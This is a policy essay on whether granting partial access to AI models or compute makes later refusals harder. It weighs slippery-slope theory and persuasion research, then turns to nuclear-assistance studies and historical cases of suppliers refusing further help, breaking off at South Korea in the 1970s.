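The claim is that refusing step two is harder after granting step one than it would have been if the supplier had granted nothing. This is hard to check because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. A government that has bought 10,000 chips may lobby fiercely for 50,000 more, but a government that has bought none may lobby just as fiercely. Lobbying after a first sale therefore supports the claim only if it is stronger than it would have been without that sale.

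Refusal can get harder in two ways. It can achieve less, because the recipient will probably reach step two without help, or it can do more harm to the supplier through lost money, lost goodwill or embarrassment.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will make decision B, which you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on the same kind of argument, also requires only that the first step make the later one more likely, not inevitable. So one supplier that granted partial access and went no further does not disprove the claim that partial access makes later refusals harder.

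The people who allow A may not be the ones who decide on B. A new administration may take office, or a company's safety team may lose an argument to its sales team. Volokh therefore thinks it is not enough that a sensible line separates A from B, because the later decision-makers must also be willing to draw it there. His examples come mostly from legislatures and courts. He suggests that the analysis may extend to administrative decisions, such as export licenses, but he did not examine those closely.

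A recipient can also keep the steps small on purpose. *Salami Tactics* (2021) recounts how the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the method with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and no single movement is clearly the forbidden one. Most commitments have unclear limits and nobody wants a fight over something trivial, so an intruder can start with a step too small to provoke a response and then take further ones.

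Gaining access through a series of small requests only works if nothing sharply divides a small step from a large one. Compute is easy to divide, since a customer with 700 chips can ask for 50 more, but handing over a model's weights is a single, obviously large step. Even with compute the tactic can fail, and Schelling suggests that a reputation for occasionally overreacting discourages people from trying it.

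### Less left to build

Granting partial access may bring the recipient closer to making for itself what it would ask for next. Volokh describes a general version of this, in which a first step lowers the cost of a second. In his imaginary vote on street cameras, 60% of voters like cameras with face recognition, 20% want cameras without it, and 20% want none. Three in ten voters in each of the first two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, face recognition costs nothing extra and 60% vote to add it, so the people who wanted plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least.

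With AI, partial access weakens later refusals mainly by reducing the recipient's remaining work. The Shanghai researchers who collected thousands of o1's answers had less left to do, so refusing them o1's weights afterward would have prevented less than refusing them everything from the start. Further access also becomes cheaper for the supplier to provide. Anthropic has already built a verification program, and adding customers to it costs less than building it did.

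The objection is that access often replaces the recipient's own efforts. A bank that rents a hosted model learns to use it but not how to train one, and may disband the team that was trying to do so. How well the premise holds depends on what the recipient would keep after a cut-off. It holds well for weights and rather weakly for ordinary hosted access. For rented compute, it depends on what the recipient trained before the cut-off.

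### Something to lose

Volokh points out that people who start using a valuable government service become a constituency for keeping and expanding it. In his example, half the residents of a place own guns, and a handgun ban is favored by 20% of owners and 75% of non-owners, which gives it 47.5% support. A training requirement then deters new buyers until only 40% of residents own guns, and support for the ban rises to 53% although neither group has changed its mind.

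Staged access also creates groups with an interest in expanding it. A chipmaker with sales in a country, a cloud company with data centers to fill, and customers whose products run on a model can all argue for the next stage.

However, existing users lose nothing when the supplier refuses the next step, so their interest in keeping access explains resistance to withdrawal better than resistance to refusal. Some early recipients would even prefer that the supplier stop, since a security company in Project Glasswing gains little when its competitors get the same model. The argument is stronger where a grant loses its value over time. A chipmaker's sales in a country will end within a few years if it cannot sell the next generation of chips there, so it needs the next approval to keep the business it won with the first.

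### Precedent

Granting something to one group can also make it harder to refuse another. Volokh imagines a state where a change needs 55% of the vote. Vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones, would get 50% and fail. Vouchers for secular private schools only would get 60% and pass. Then 60% would vote to include religious schools, because some people who opposed vouchers altogether dislike unequal treatment more.

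If a developer installs its weights in one ally's data center and then refuses another ally, the second ally will want to know why the developer trusts it less. The refusal would be an insult, which it would not have been if the developer had refused everyone.

Suppliers, unlike courts, do not have to treat like cases alike. BIS decides licenses for Malaysia and Brazil one at a time. An unpublished decision is also a poor precedent because the next applicant cannot cite it. Volokh doubts that a judge can stop later judges from extending a ruling just by writing that they should not. But judges have to give principled reasons for the distinctions they draw, and a company choosing its customers usually does not.

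### Access that feels owed

Recipients may come to see access as theirs by right. Schelling argues that someone who crosses a line unchallenged sets a precedent and acquires something like squatters' rights. Volokh describes a related tendency to assume that whatever the law allows must be proper. After the September 11 attacks, Congress debated tracking people's internet use. Both sides mostly took it for granted that tracking the phone numbers people dialed was acceptable, a practice the Supreme Court had approved 22 years earlier.

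A first step can also make a second step look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

A recipient's grievance does not oblige the supplier to do anything, though. A recipient refused all access may also feel more wronged than one given partial access. Suppliers can influence expectations too. OpenAI requires separate approval for its newest cyber model, which probably teaches customers not to count on access to the next one.

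### Officials who defend their judgment

Refusing step two because the recipient is untrustworthy implies that step one was a mistake, which the officials who approved it will be reluctant to admit. Volokh notes that a policy's influential backers often help evaluate it and may unknowingly lean toward a favorable verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI each judge whether their own programs have gone well enough to expand.

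The psychology behind this argument is less settled than it once looked. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who act against their beliefs feel uncomfortable and may change those beliefs to fit their actions. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discusses a multi-laboratory study that failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard experiments, but cautions that the failure does not refute the theory.

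Officials also leave, and their successors may be glad to call the earlier decision a mistake.

### Experiments with small requests

Psychologists have run experiments on a similar claim since the 1960s. They study the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person asks for a small favor first and a larger one later. In staged access the supplier receives the requests, so these experiments bear on whether granting partial access makes it more willing to grant fuller access later.

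*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) pooled the early experiments and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between hearing a small request first and agreeing to the large one was r = 0.17. If half of all the people asked agree, that means about 58.5% of those who heard the small request first agree, compared with 41.5% of the rest. A 17-point gap would matter in a real negotiation, but later results are weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in two countries. Making the small request first increased agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

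The best conditions also leave out most of what AI suppliers do. The technique needs a good cause, and its effect depends on whether an incentive came with the first request. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. Those people were less likely to see themselves as altruistic than people who had signed for nothing, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a food drive. A company that sells chips at a profit has little reason to conclude that it is a generous sort of company. (The 1984 review considers this explanation, that people infer their character from what they have done, seriously flawed, so the point about payment is safer than the theory behind it.)

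Refusing a first request can also affect how someone responds to the next one. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that the technique had a correlation of 0.126 with agreeing to the smaller request, but only 0.052, which was not statistically significant, with actually carrying it out. A supplier that initially refuses all access may therefore become slightly more willing to promise a compromise. This would narrow the difference between refusing outright and granting partial access, which the argument depends on.

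This evidence gives the claim only a little support, because the subjects were individuals answering a stranger, whereas a ministry considering an export license has lawyers, rivals and several weeks to decide.

### The case for dependence

The opposing argument is that a supplier with something to take away has more power than one that never supplied anything. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left Italy. The army could not do without those supplies, and the threat worked.

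An AI developer can similarly threaten to cut off hosted customers, and a cloud company can threaten to cut off those who rent its chips, but these threats have little effect on someone who already has the weights. The supplier also has to promise continued access to customers who comply, because cutting them off too would leave the others no reason to comply.

A recipient's dependence can also weaken over time, since even one threat gives it a reason to look for another supplier. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a relationship in which one party makes repeated offers and a second party can accept or leave for an alternative whose value only the second party knows. If small, temporary shocks also affect the second party's willingness to stay, the offers can keep getting worse until it leaves. A supplier that keeps pressing its advantage may lose the recipient in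 much the same way.

Early access also shows the supplier how a recipient behaves. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a poorer country to learn whether the firm can handle a large project. An AI supplier can similarly check whether a customer protects its logins and keeps to approved uses.

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested gradual increases in stakes in a game where a group succeeded only if every member contributed. They randomly assigned players to stakes that were high from the start, jumped from low to high, or rose slowly. The groups whose stakes rose slowly cooperated best once the stakes were high.

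But those players all gained when the group succeeded, whereas a recipient that plans to misuse a model can behave perfectly until it gets one worth misusing. *Building Trust*, which examines dealings with people whose trustworthiness is hidden, finds that building trust gradually sometimes leaves the two sides with less in total than an all-or-nothing choice.

The last part of the case for partial access is that flat denial speeds up self-supply, because a recipient that can buy nothing has a strong reason to build its own and no supplier to offend by doing so. But a recipient refused at the second step has much the same reason to build, and it can use what it learned from the first. Partial access slows self-supply only if it is good and reliable enough that the recipient stops building. A state that expects to be cut off may accept the access and build anyway.

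### An illustration with invented numbers

Let H be the harm of granting step two, p the chance that the recipient succeeds anyway, and R the cost of refusing. Refusal prevents the harm only if the recipient would otherwise have failed to get there, so on average it prevents (1 − p) × H. Refusing pays when

(1 − p) × H > R

The table sets H at 100. The supplier's expected loss is then 100 if it grants access and p × 100 + R if it refuses. The last column gives the smaller of the two.

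| Situation | p | R | Harm prevented by refusing | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing granted yet | 0.2 | 50 | 80 | Refuse | 70 |
| After step one | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Grant | 100 |
| After step one, with a threat to cut supply | 0.3 | 60 | 70 | Refuse | 90 |

In the second row, p is higher because the recipient has less left to build, and R is higher because of customers, precedents, expectations and pride. The higher R alone would not have changed the decision, since refusing would still have prevented 80 at a cost of 60, but the higher p alone would have produced a tie. With these numbers, a supplier should worry more about what the recipient learns than about its objections to a refusal.

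A credible threat to cut supply makes refusal the better choice again, but by a margin of only 10, down from 30 originally. The threat would have to lower p to 0.1 to restore the original margin. Refusing can therefore become harder and still be the better choice, so an earlier grant may have done damage even if the supplier later refuses successfully.

As the last column shows, taking step one raises the expected loss at the next decision from 70 to 100, or to 90 with the threat. Step one is therefore worth taking only if its benefits exceed 30, or 20 if the threat is credible. Refusing it regardless of the benefits would also be a mistake, which Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency," where people reject a useful first step because they fear the second.

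The formula leaves out time, so it treats a recipient that succeeds in five years like one that succeeds next month. This undervalues refusal if defenders can use the delay. The formula also leaves out the sales a supplier loses by carrying out the threat, and once R passes 70, granting is better again. The threat might also frighten a recipient into working faster, which would raise p instead of lowering it.

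### Gates fixed in advance

One remedy is to make the second step harder to take before taking the first. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns could make gun registration easier to pass, because owners would have less reason to fear confiscation later. A supplier that could bind itself to refuse later requests could likewise grant more access now with less risk. Volokh also advises opponents of the second step to negotiate how the first will be evaluated while it is still under debate, when they have the most bargaining power. For an AI supplier, that would mean choosing the test and the evaluator before the first customer gets access.

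A published gate addresses several of the five premises, but it does not change what recipients have already learned. It gives refused applicants a reason for the unequal treatment, makes clear to recipients what not to expect, and can take the decision away from the officials who approved the first step.

Whoever sets the conditions for access can usually change them. Schelling observes that commitments would be worthless if people could undo them by declaration. To be believed, a party has to make backing out impossible or damaging to itself, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. AI suppliers have seldom done this. The AI Diffusion Rule's three-year caps did not last through a change of president.

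A supplier can also widen access without violating a gate's conditions. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing broke no promise, because the company's gate covered only general release. Vague conditions make this even easier. Numerical conditions are clearer, but a compute limit needs regular revision, and each revision reopens the argument over where to set it.

When a supplier promises to refuse access until a recipient passes an audit, it also seems to promise access once the recipient passes. The gate therefore makes refusal easier before the audit but harder afterward, which is a problem if a new danger appears that the audit did not cover. The supplier can reserve the right to refuse for other reasons, but doing so weakens its commitment.

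Some designs would limit later expansion more firmly. Volokh suggests that a city could buy cameras that do not work with face-recognition software, and a developer could similarly build a hosted service with no way to export the weights. Access could expire unless someone renews it. Decisions about access could also go to a body that earns nothing from expanding it.

### Evidence that would separate the arguments

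If partial access makes later refusals harder, recipients that got the first stage of access should get the second more often than similar recipients that got nothing. If dependence strengthens the supplier's position, recipients with partial access should accept refusals and give up their own programs more often than similar recipients without it.

Similar recipients are hard to find for comparison because suppliers choose whom to supply. They tend to grant step one to recipients they trust, then grant step two to many of the same recipients for the same reason. The first grant would then seem to lead to the second even if it had no effect. This selection also makes the case for dependence look stronger than it is, since recipients picked for their reliability would probably have behaved well without any threat.

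Better evidence would come from similar recipients that a supplier treated differently for an unrelated reason. For example, a developer short of chips might admit half of its qualified applicants in March and the rest in September. If it chose the March group by lottery, it could compare the outcomes of the two groups' later requests with little extra effort.

Documents can also help distinguish the five premises, because each would produce different evidence. If precedent matters, applicants will cite access granted to others. If officials are protecting their reputations, refusals should become more common after those officials leave. If the recipient's own progress matters most, refusals should fail more often after a supplier has shared know-how than after it has sold a finished product.

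Much of the record is missing, though. Suppliers do not always announce refusals, recipients may not ask when they expect one, and a threat that works quietly leaves no record. Volokh recommends studying cases where slippage looked likely but did not happen. AI is too new to offer many such cases, but governments have been deciding whether to share nuclear technology since the 1940s.

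## Whether nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons

After the Second World War, the United States was determined to share its nuclear technology with almost nobody. It shut out even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different policy, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations. Other countries would get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, supervised by an international agency. Governments founded that agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957.

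The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to receive or make them, not to seek help in making them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty's nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament.

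IAEA safeguards resemble a bank audit. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors check the report with measurements, seals and cameras. They look for amounts large enough to make a basic bomb, which the agency assumes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of weapons-grade uranium (Kroenig 2009, *Importing the Bomb*). Inspectors can report missing material but cannot stop a government from taking it, and they may not know about a plant the government never declared. A 1997 agreement, the Additional Protocol, widened their access, but states seeking secret capabilities have avoided bringing it into force, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

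### Enrichment and reprocessing

A country with a power reactor must still enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to get the material for a bomb.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors can run on uranium enriched to 2 or 3%, while weapons need about 90%, according to Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008). A plant that enriches uranium to 3% for reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the sorting needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 993 are not uranium-235. The plant has to remove about 767 of those to reach 3%, and only 225 more to reach 90%.

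Every uranium-fueled reactor produces some plutonium as it runs, but the plutonium stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it. A country can then use the plutonium in new fuel or in a weapon. Even light-water reactors, the most common type, produce plutonium that could be used in a weapon, as Miller (2017) explains in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

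Enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive steps because the same plant can produce material for reactor fuel or for weapons. A country that buys its fuel abroad and leaves the plutonium in the used fuel has neither capability. Either type of plant is hard to justify on cost for a country with only a few reactors, so a request from such a country attracts suspicion.

### Peaceful cooperation and weapons programs

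In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine countries have them today, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether decades of assistance raised or lowered that number.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes the broadest argument that nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to get the bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even help that suppliers considered innocuous, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood.

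Fuhrmann argues that assistance can spread weapons even when the recipient is honest about its intentions, because it trains engineers and creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which make it easier for a later government to start a bomb program. He gives the example of Iran. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it in the 1960s, when the two countries were friendly.

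Miller objects that an agreement is a poor measure of assistance. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller also considers it close to a tautology that general nuclear know-how is associated with nuclear weapons, since nobody can build a weapon without some know-how. Fuhrmann had partly addressed the first objection in his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, which separated agreements by type. Miller acknowledges that those on nuclear power were still associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons. This makes it less likely that some other kind of agreement produced the result, but it does not explain how an agreement that led to no reactor could have had much effect.

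Matthew Kroenig, also a political scientist, disagrees with Fuhrmann about which assistance is dangerous. He found that countries that had ever received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He was one of four critics who debated Fuhrmann's article with him in the journal *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). At a Carnegie Endowment event, Kroenig argued that help with a light-water reactor poses less of a threat than help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. Fuhrmann argues that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof."

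The difference between starting a weapons program and finishing one may explain some of the disagreement. Help with reactors could make a government more likely to start a program without bringing it much closer to finishing, and Kroenig's published results concern finishing. But Fuhrmann also reports an effect on finishing, and Kroenig writes that his findings on sensitive assistance hold for earlier stages too, so their findings on reactors still conflict.

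The IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs, also gives technical aid that may help weapons programs. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied this aid. Miller summarizes their finding as a link between weapons and aid on the fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The result is narrower than Fuhrmann's and involves the same technologies that worry Kroenig. But a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of aid, so the request could be a result of its interest in weapons rather than a cause.

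### Help with the sensitive steps

Kroenig counted assistance as sensitive if a country received help designing or building a bomb, help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a significant quantity of weapons-grade material. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The outcome is getting the bomb, which he dates from a country's first nuclear test or, if it did not test right away, from its first usable weapon.

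Countries that had received sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as similar countries that had not. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, those that had received assistance were about 4.4 times as likely. The second figure is more useful because all the countries in that comparison wanted a bomb enough to work on it.

Help from another country would matter because uranium is hard to enrich. The gas centrifuges used to enrich it spin at roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. Iraq tried several enrichment methods without success between 1981 and 1991. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

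The size of the effect is much less certain. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% range of about 2.3 to 28 times for the first figure and 1.1 to 17 times for the second. Of the 12 countries that received sensitive assistance, only China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by 2000. The result holds if any one of these three is dropped from the analysis, but loses statistical significance if any two are. North Korea, which received enrichment help from Pakistan, tested a bomb in 2006, too late to be included.

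Some of the coding is also debatable. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in a review that Kroenig's definition excludes Britain's part in the American wartime project, although the United States essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig also presents Egypt as a country that failed to find a supplier, yet his own list includes French help with reprocessing in 1980.

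The three successful recipients had suppliers that were helping them toward a bomb. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli scientists watch its tests. The Soviet Union wanted China to be stronger against the United States, and China wanted Pakistan to be stronger against India. These cases show what a willing supplier can do for a weapons program, but they are weaker evidence about a supplier that sells one sensitive plant and hopes the recipient will stop there. Japan, which got French help with reprocessing from 1971, and Brazil, which got German help from 1979, are closer to that situation, and neither built a bomb.

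### Power reactors

Miller asked whether countries that generate nuclear power, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He used yearly country data from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. The main outcome was the start of a weapons program.

| Situation | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year | Approximate number of starts |
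|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 11 |

The last column multiplies each percentage by the number of yearly observations it is based on. The resulting counts are so small that one government's decision can reverse the comparison. Energy programs look dangerous if the analysis includes reactors under construction, but slightly protective if it includes only those in operation.

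Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons program were 1.4 times as high for countries with a reactor operating or under construction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24 in the same model. Energy programs had a negative effect in seven of Miller's nine models, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of them.

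He also looked at whether countries that started a weapons program finished it. Four of the nine with energy programs (44%) acquired nuclear weapons, compared with three of the eight without them (38%). Counting North Korea as a country with an energy program changes the rates to 50% and about 29%, which would look like a substantial advantage for countries with energy programs.

Miller concedes that so few cases limit his ability to detect an effect. His definition also leaves out research reactors, although India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in one that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. His results are good evidence that power reactors do not commonly lead to bombs, but they do not settle whether civilian assistance as a whole helped spread nuclear weapons.

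He proposes two reasons why power reactors have done so little to spread weapons. They attract inspectors and spies, and they make sanctions more painful because most countries depend on foreign suppliers to keep them running. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. A government that wants a bomb may do better without a power program. Israel and North Korea both built reactors in secret, and Iraq worked on enrichment largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. In 1983, the CIA judged that Iraq's ability to build weapons by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign government supplying a large reactor.

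Suppliers imposed these restraints because they feared that reactors would spread nuclear weapons. Miller suggests that this fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy." If he is right, reactors have a good safety record partly because they came with inspections and imported fuel, and a supplier that dropped these conditions could not count on the same record.

### Technology as a reward for joining

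Assistance may also have slowed the spread of weapons by drawing countries into the treaty. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that studies of recipients' weapons programs leave out this effect. After India's test in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons uses case studies of governments' decisions to show that the offer of technology helped persuade them to join. Membership then gives a government more to lose if it later decides to build a bomb.

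Gibbons measures whether countries joined an agreement, which falls short of giving up weapons. A government with no interest in a bomb gives up little by signing, and one with a secret program can sign and continue it, as Iraq and Libya did. Kroenig found that treaty members were less likely to get the bomb, but some joined because they had already decided against it. The reward for joining was not always reliable, either. Fuhrmann found that countries that had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive civilian technology than those that had not. But his data start well before 1974, and Gibbons mainly describes what suppliers did afterward.

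Her argument is strongest for undecided countries. An offer of reactors could persuade them to sign, and suppliers that refused outright would have had nothing to trade.

### Who asks and who supplies

Countries did not receive nuclear assistance at random in any of these studies, so those that received it may already have differed from the rest. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started weapons programs before they began building power reactors. Fuhrmann himself found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Some of the link between assistance and weapons may therefore exist because weapons programs led to assistance. Miller reduces this problem by measuring energy programs a year before the outcome, but a government can want a bomb for more than a year before it acts.

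Fuhrmann (2009) finds in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that suppliers favor allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbor may attract help and want a bomb for the same reason, even if the help does nothing for its weapons program. This makes assistance look more dangerous than it is. Assistance can also look safer than it is, because allies of a nuclear power can rely on its protection and have less need for their own bomb, and suppliers may turn away the applicants they trust least.

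Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching observations of countries that had received sensitive assistance with similar observations of countries that had not. Before matching, 76% of the first group and 27% of the second were involved in a lasting rivalry with another country. Afterward, the shares were 77% and 74%. The estimated effect rose to nearly 13 times, although the standard error implies a range of about 1.7 to 96.

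Matching balances only the factors researchers can measure. Kroenig had data on income, industry, rivalries and alliances, but not on how badly a government wanted a bomb or whether its supplier wanted it to have one. His comparison among countries with weapons programs partly addresses the first gap but not the second, which is serious because the three main suppliers were helping on purpose.

### What the studies measure

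| Study | Form of supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation | Starting a weapons program; getting the bomb |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Pursuing or getting the bomb |
| Kroenig | Help with bombs, weapons-grade material, enrichment or reprocessing | Getting the bomb |
| Miller | No direct measure; power reactors operating or under construction | Starting a weapons program; getting the bomb |
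| Gibbons | Offers of technology, mostly with conditions after 1974 | Joining non-proliferation agreements |

These studies do not measure how suppliers respond to a second request. They are therefore relevant to only one premise of the claim that partial access makes later refusals harder, which is that a recipient with some access has less left to build. Kroenig's results support that premise for sensitive technology. The evidence on reactors is mixed, and Miller's figures suggest that any effect of power reactors is small compared with the effect of a country's own industry.

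In the formula from the previous section, these studies help estimate p, the chance that the recipient succeeds anyway, but not R, the difficulty of refusing. Whether a recipient built a bomb does not show how hard its supplier found it to say no. One supplier may have granted every request from a customer that never wanted weapons. Another may have refused everything after the first sale with little difficulty, and the recipient still built a bomb.

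*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* addresses the question of refusal more directly, using a mathematical model. Donors in the model negotiate with a country that might build a bomb, without knowing how good its scientists are. Assistance shortens the time the country needs, which weakens the donors' bargaining position. It also reveals how capable the country is, which helps the donors judge what else they need to offer, and sometimes the value of that knowledge outweighs the lost leverage. In Miller's account of fuel supplies, by contrast, assistance gives the supplier leverage when a country runs its power stations on imported fuel. The supplier loses much of that leverage if it also provides an enrichment plant, because the recipient can then make its own fuel.

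## Nuclear suppliers that refused after first supplying

Evidence on how suppliers respond to a second request comes mainly from individual cases. The important facts in each case are what the supplier had already provided, what it then refused or cut off, what the recipient did next, and whether the supplier stuck to its decision.

### Britain after 1946

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' atomic work, and about two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A year later they privately agreed to continue the partnership after the war. Few people in Washington knew about these agreements. In August 1946 the McMahon Act barred the US government from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if Congress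 had seen the wartime agreement.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its scientists had learned a good deal about weapon design, but the Americans had kept them away from the reactors that made plutonium, so they had to work out much of the production process themselves. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work. Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952.

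The United States kept refusing, with small exceptions, until 1958. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. Congress changed the law to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons, so an ally that had accepted the American refusal and not developed weapons would not have qualified.

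The wartime partnership left Britain with less to build itself. But Britain would probably have built a bomb without Los Alamos, only later. It had strong physicists, and British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, before the American project was fully under way. Despite the partnership, Congress easily refused further help in 1946, partly because it didn't know what Roosevelt had promised.

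### China after 1959

China decided to seek a bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, training, and the design and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In October 1957 it also promised a prototype bomb. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the prototype, citing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. Nikita Khrushchev had also come to distrust Mao Zedong, whose shelling of Taiwan-held islands the year before had risked war with the United States. In 1960 Moscow recalled its advisers, including more than 200 nuclear specialists.

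Chinese officials named their bomb project 596 after the date of the Soviet letter of refusal, June 1959. Their engineers finished the Lanzhou enrichment plant, and China tested a uranium bomb in October 1964, a little over five years after the refusal.

The Soviet Union never resumed its help. Refusing was easy enough, but by then it could achieve much less, because China had a partly built plant and people trained to run it. Of all the cases, this one best supports the argument that partial access leaves the recipient less to build. It does not show that Soviet help gave China the idea of building a bomb, since Mao had already decided to build one after years of American nuclear threats.

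### India and the Tarapur fuel

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with the Cirus research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but neither supplier required inspections. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and enriched uranium to run them for 30 years. The IAEA inspected the Tarapur reactors.

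In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from Cirus and called the explosion peaceful. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days and ended it in 1976. India finished a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan by itself and went on to build more of the same type. Canada refused to resume its help for more than 30 years, but it never got Cirus back.

The United States found it much harder to refuse. India had not broken the rules at Tarapur, so American fuel shipments continued. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period, the Act stopped such exports to countries without nuclear-weapon status under the treaty unless they accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. India refused this condition. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, voted against two shipments, but President Jimmy Carter overruled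 it because he wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46.

India also had some leverage. The used fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium, and Indian officials argued that if the United States broke its contract, India could reprocess that fuel as it liked. A cut-off might therefore have ended the restrictions the United States was trying to extend. The United States stopped supplying fuel, as its law required, but helped India find a replacement. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel, and China and Russia did so later.

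India tested more bombs in 1998. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered it civilian nuclear trade, and in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their rules. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and kept the rest for its own purposes. According to Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, a later arrangement let India reprocess material subject to American control rights.

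The 30-year contract is good evidence that a recipient can come to feel it is owed access, and in this case India had a legal argument. The 2008 exemption, by contrast, came about because India already had the bomb that the refusal was meant to prevent, and Washington wanted a partner against China. The Bush administration predicted that reactor sales would follow, but no American company has sold India a reactor since (Arms Control Association, 2026).

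### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

In the mid-1970s South Korea depended on the United States for about 40,000 troops, its first power reactor and the loans to pay for it. President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons program after Washington withdrew an army division in 1971. In 1975 his government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

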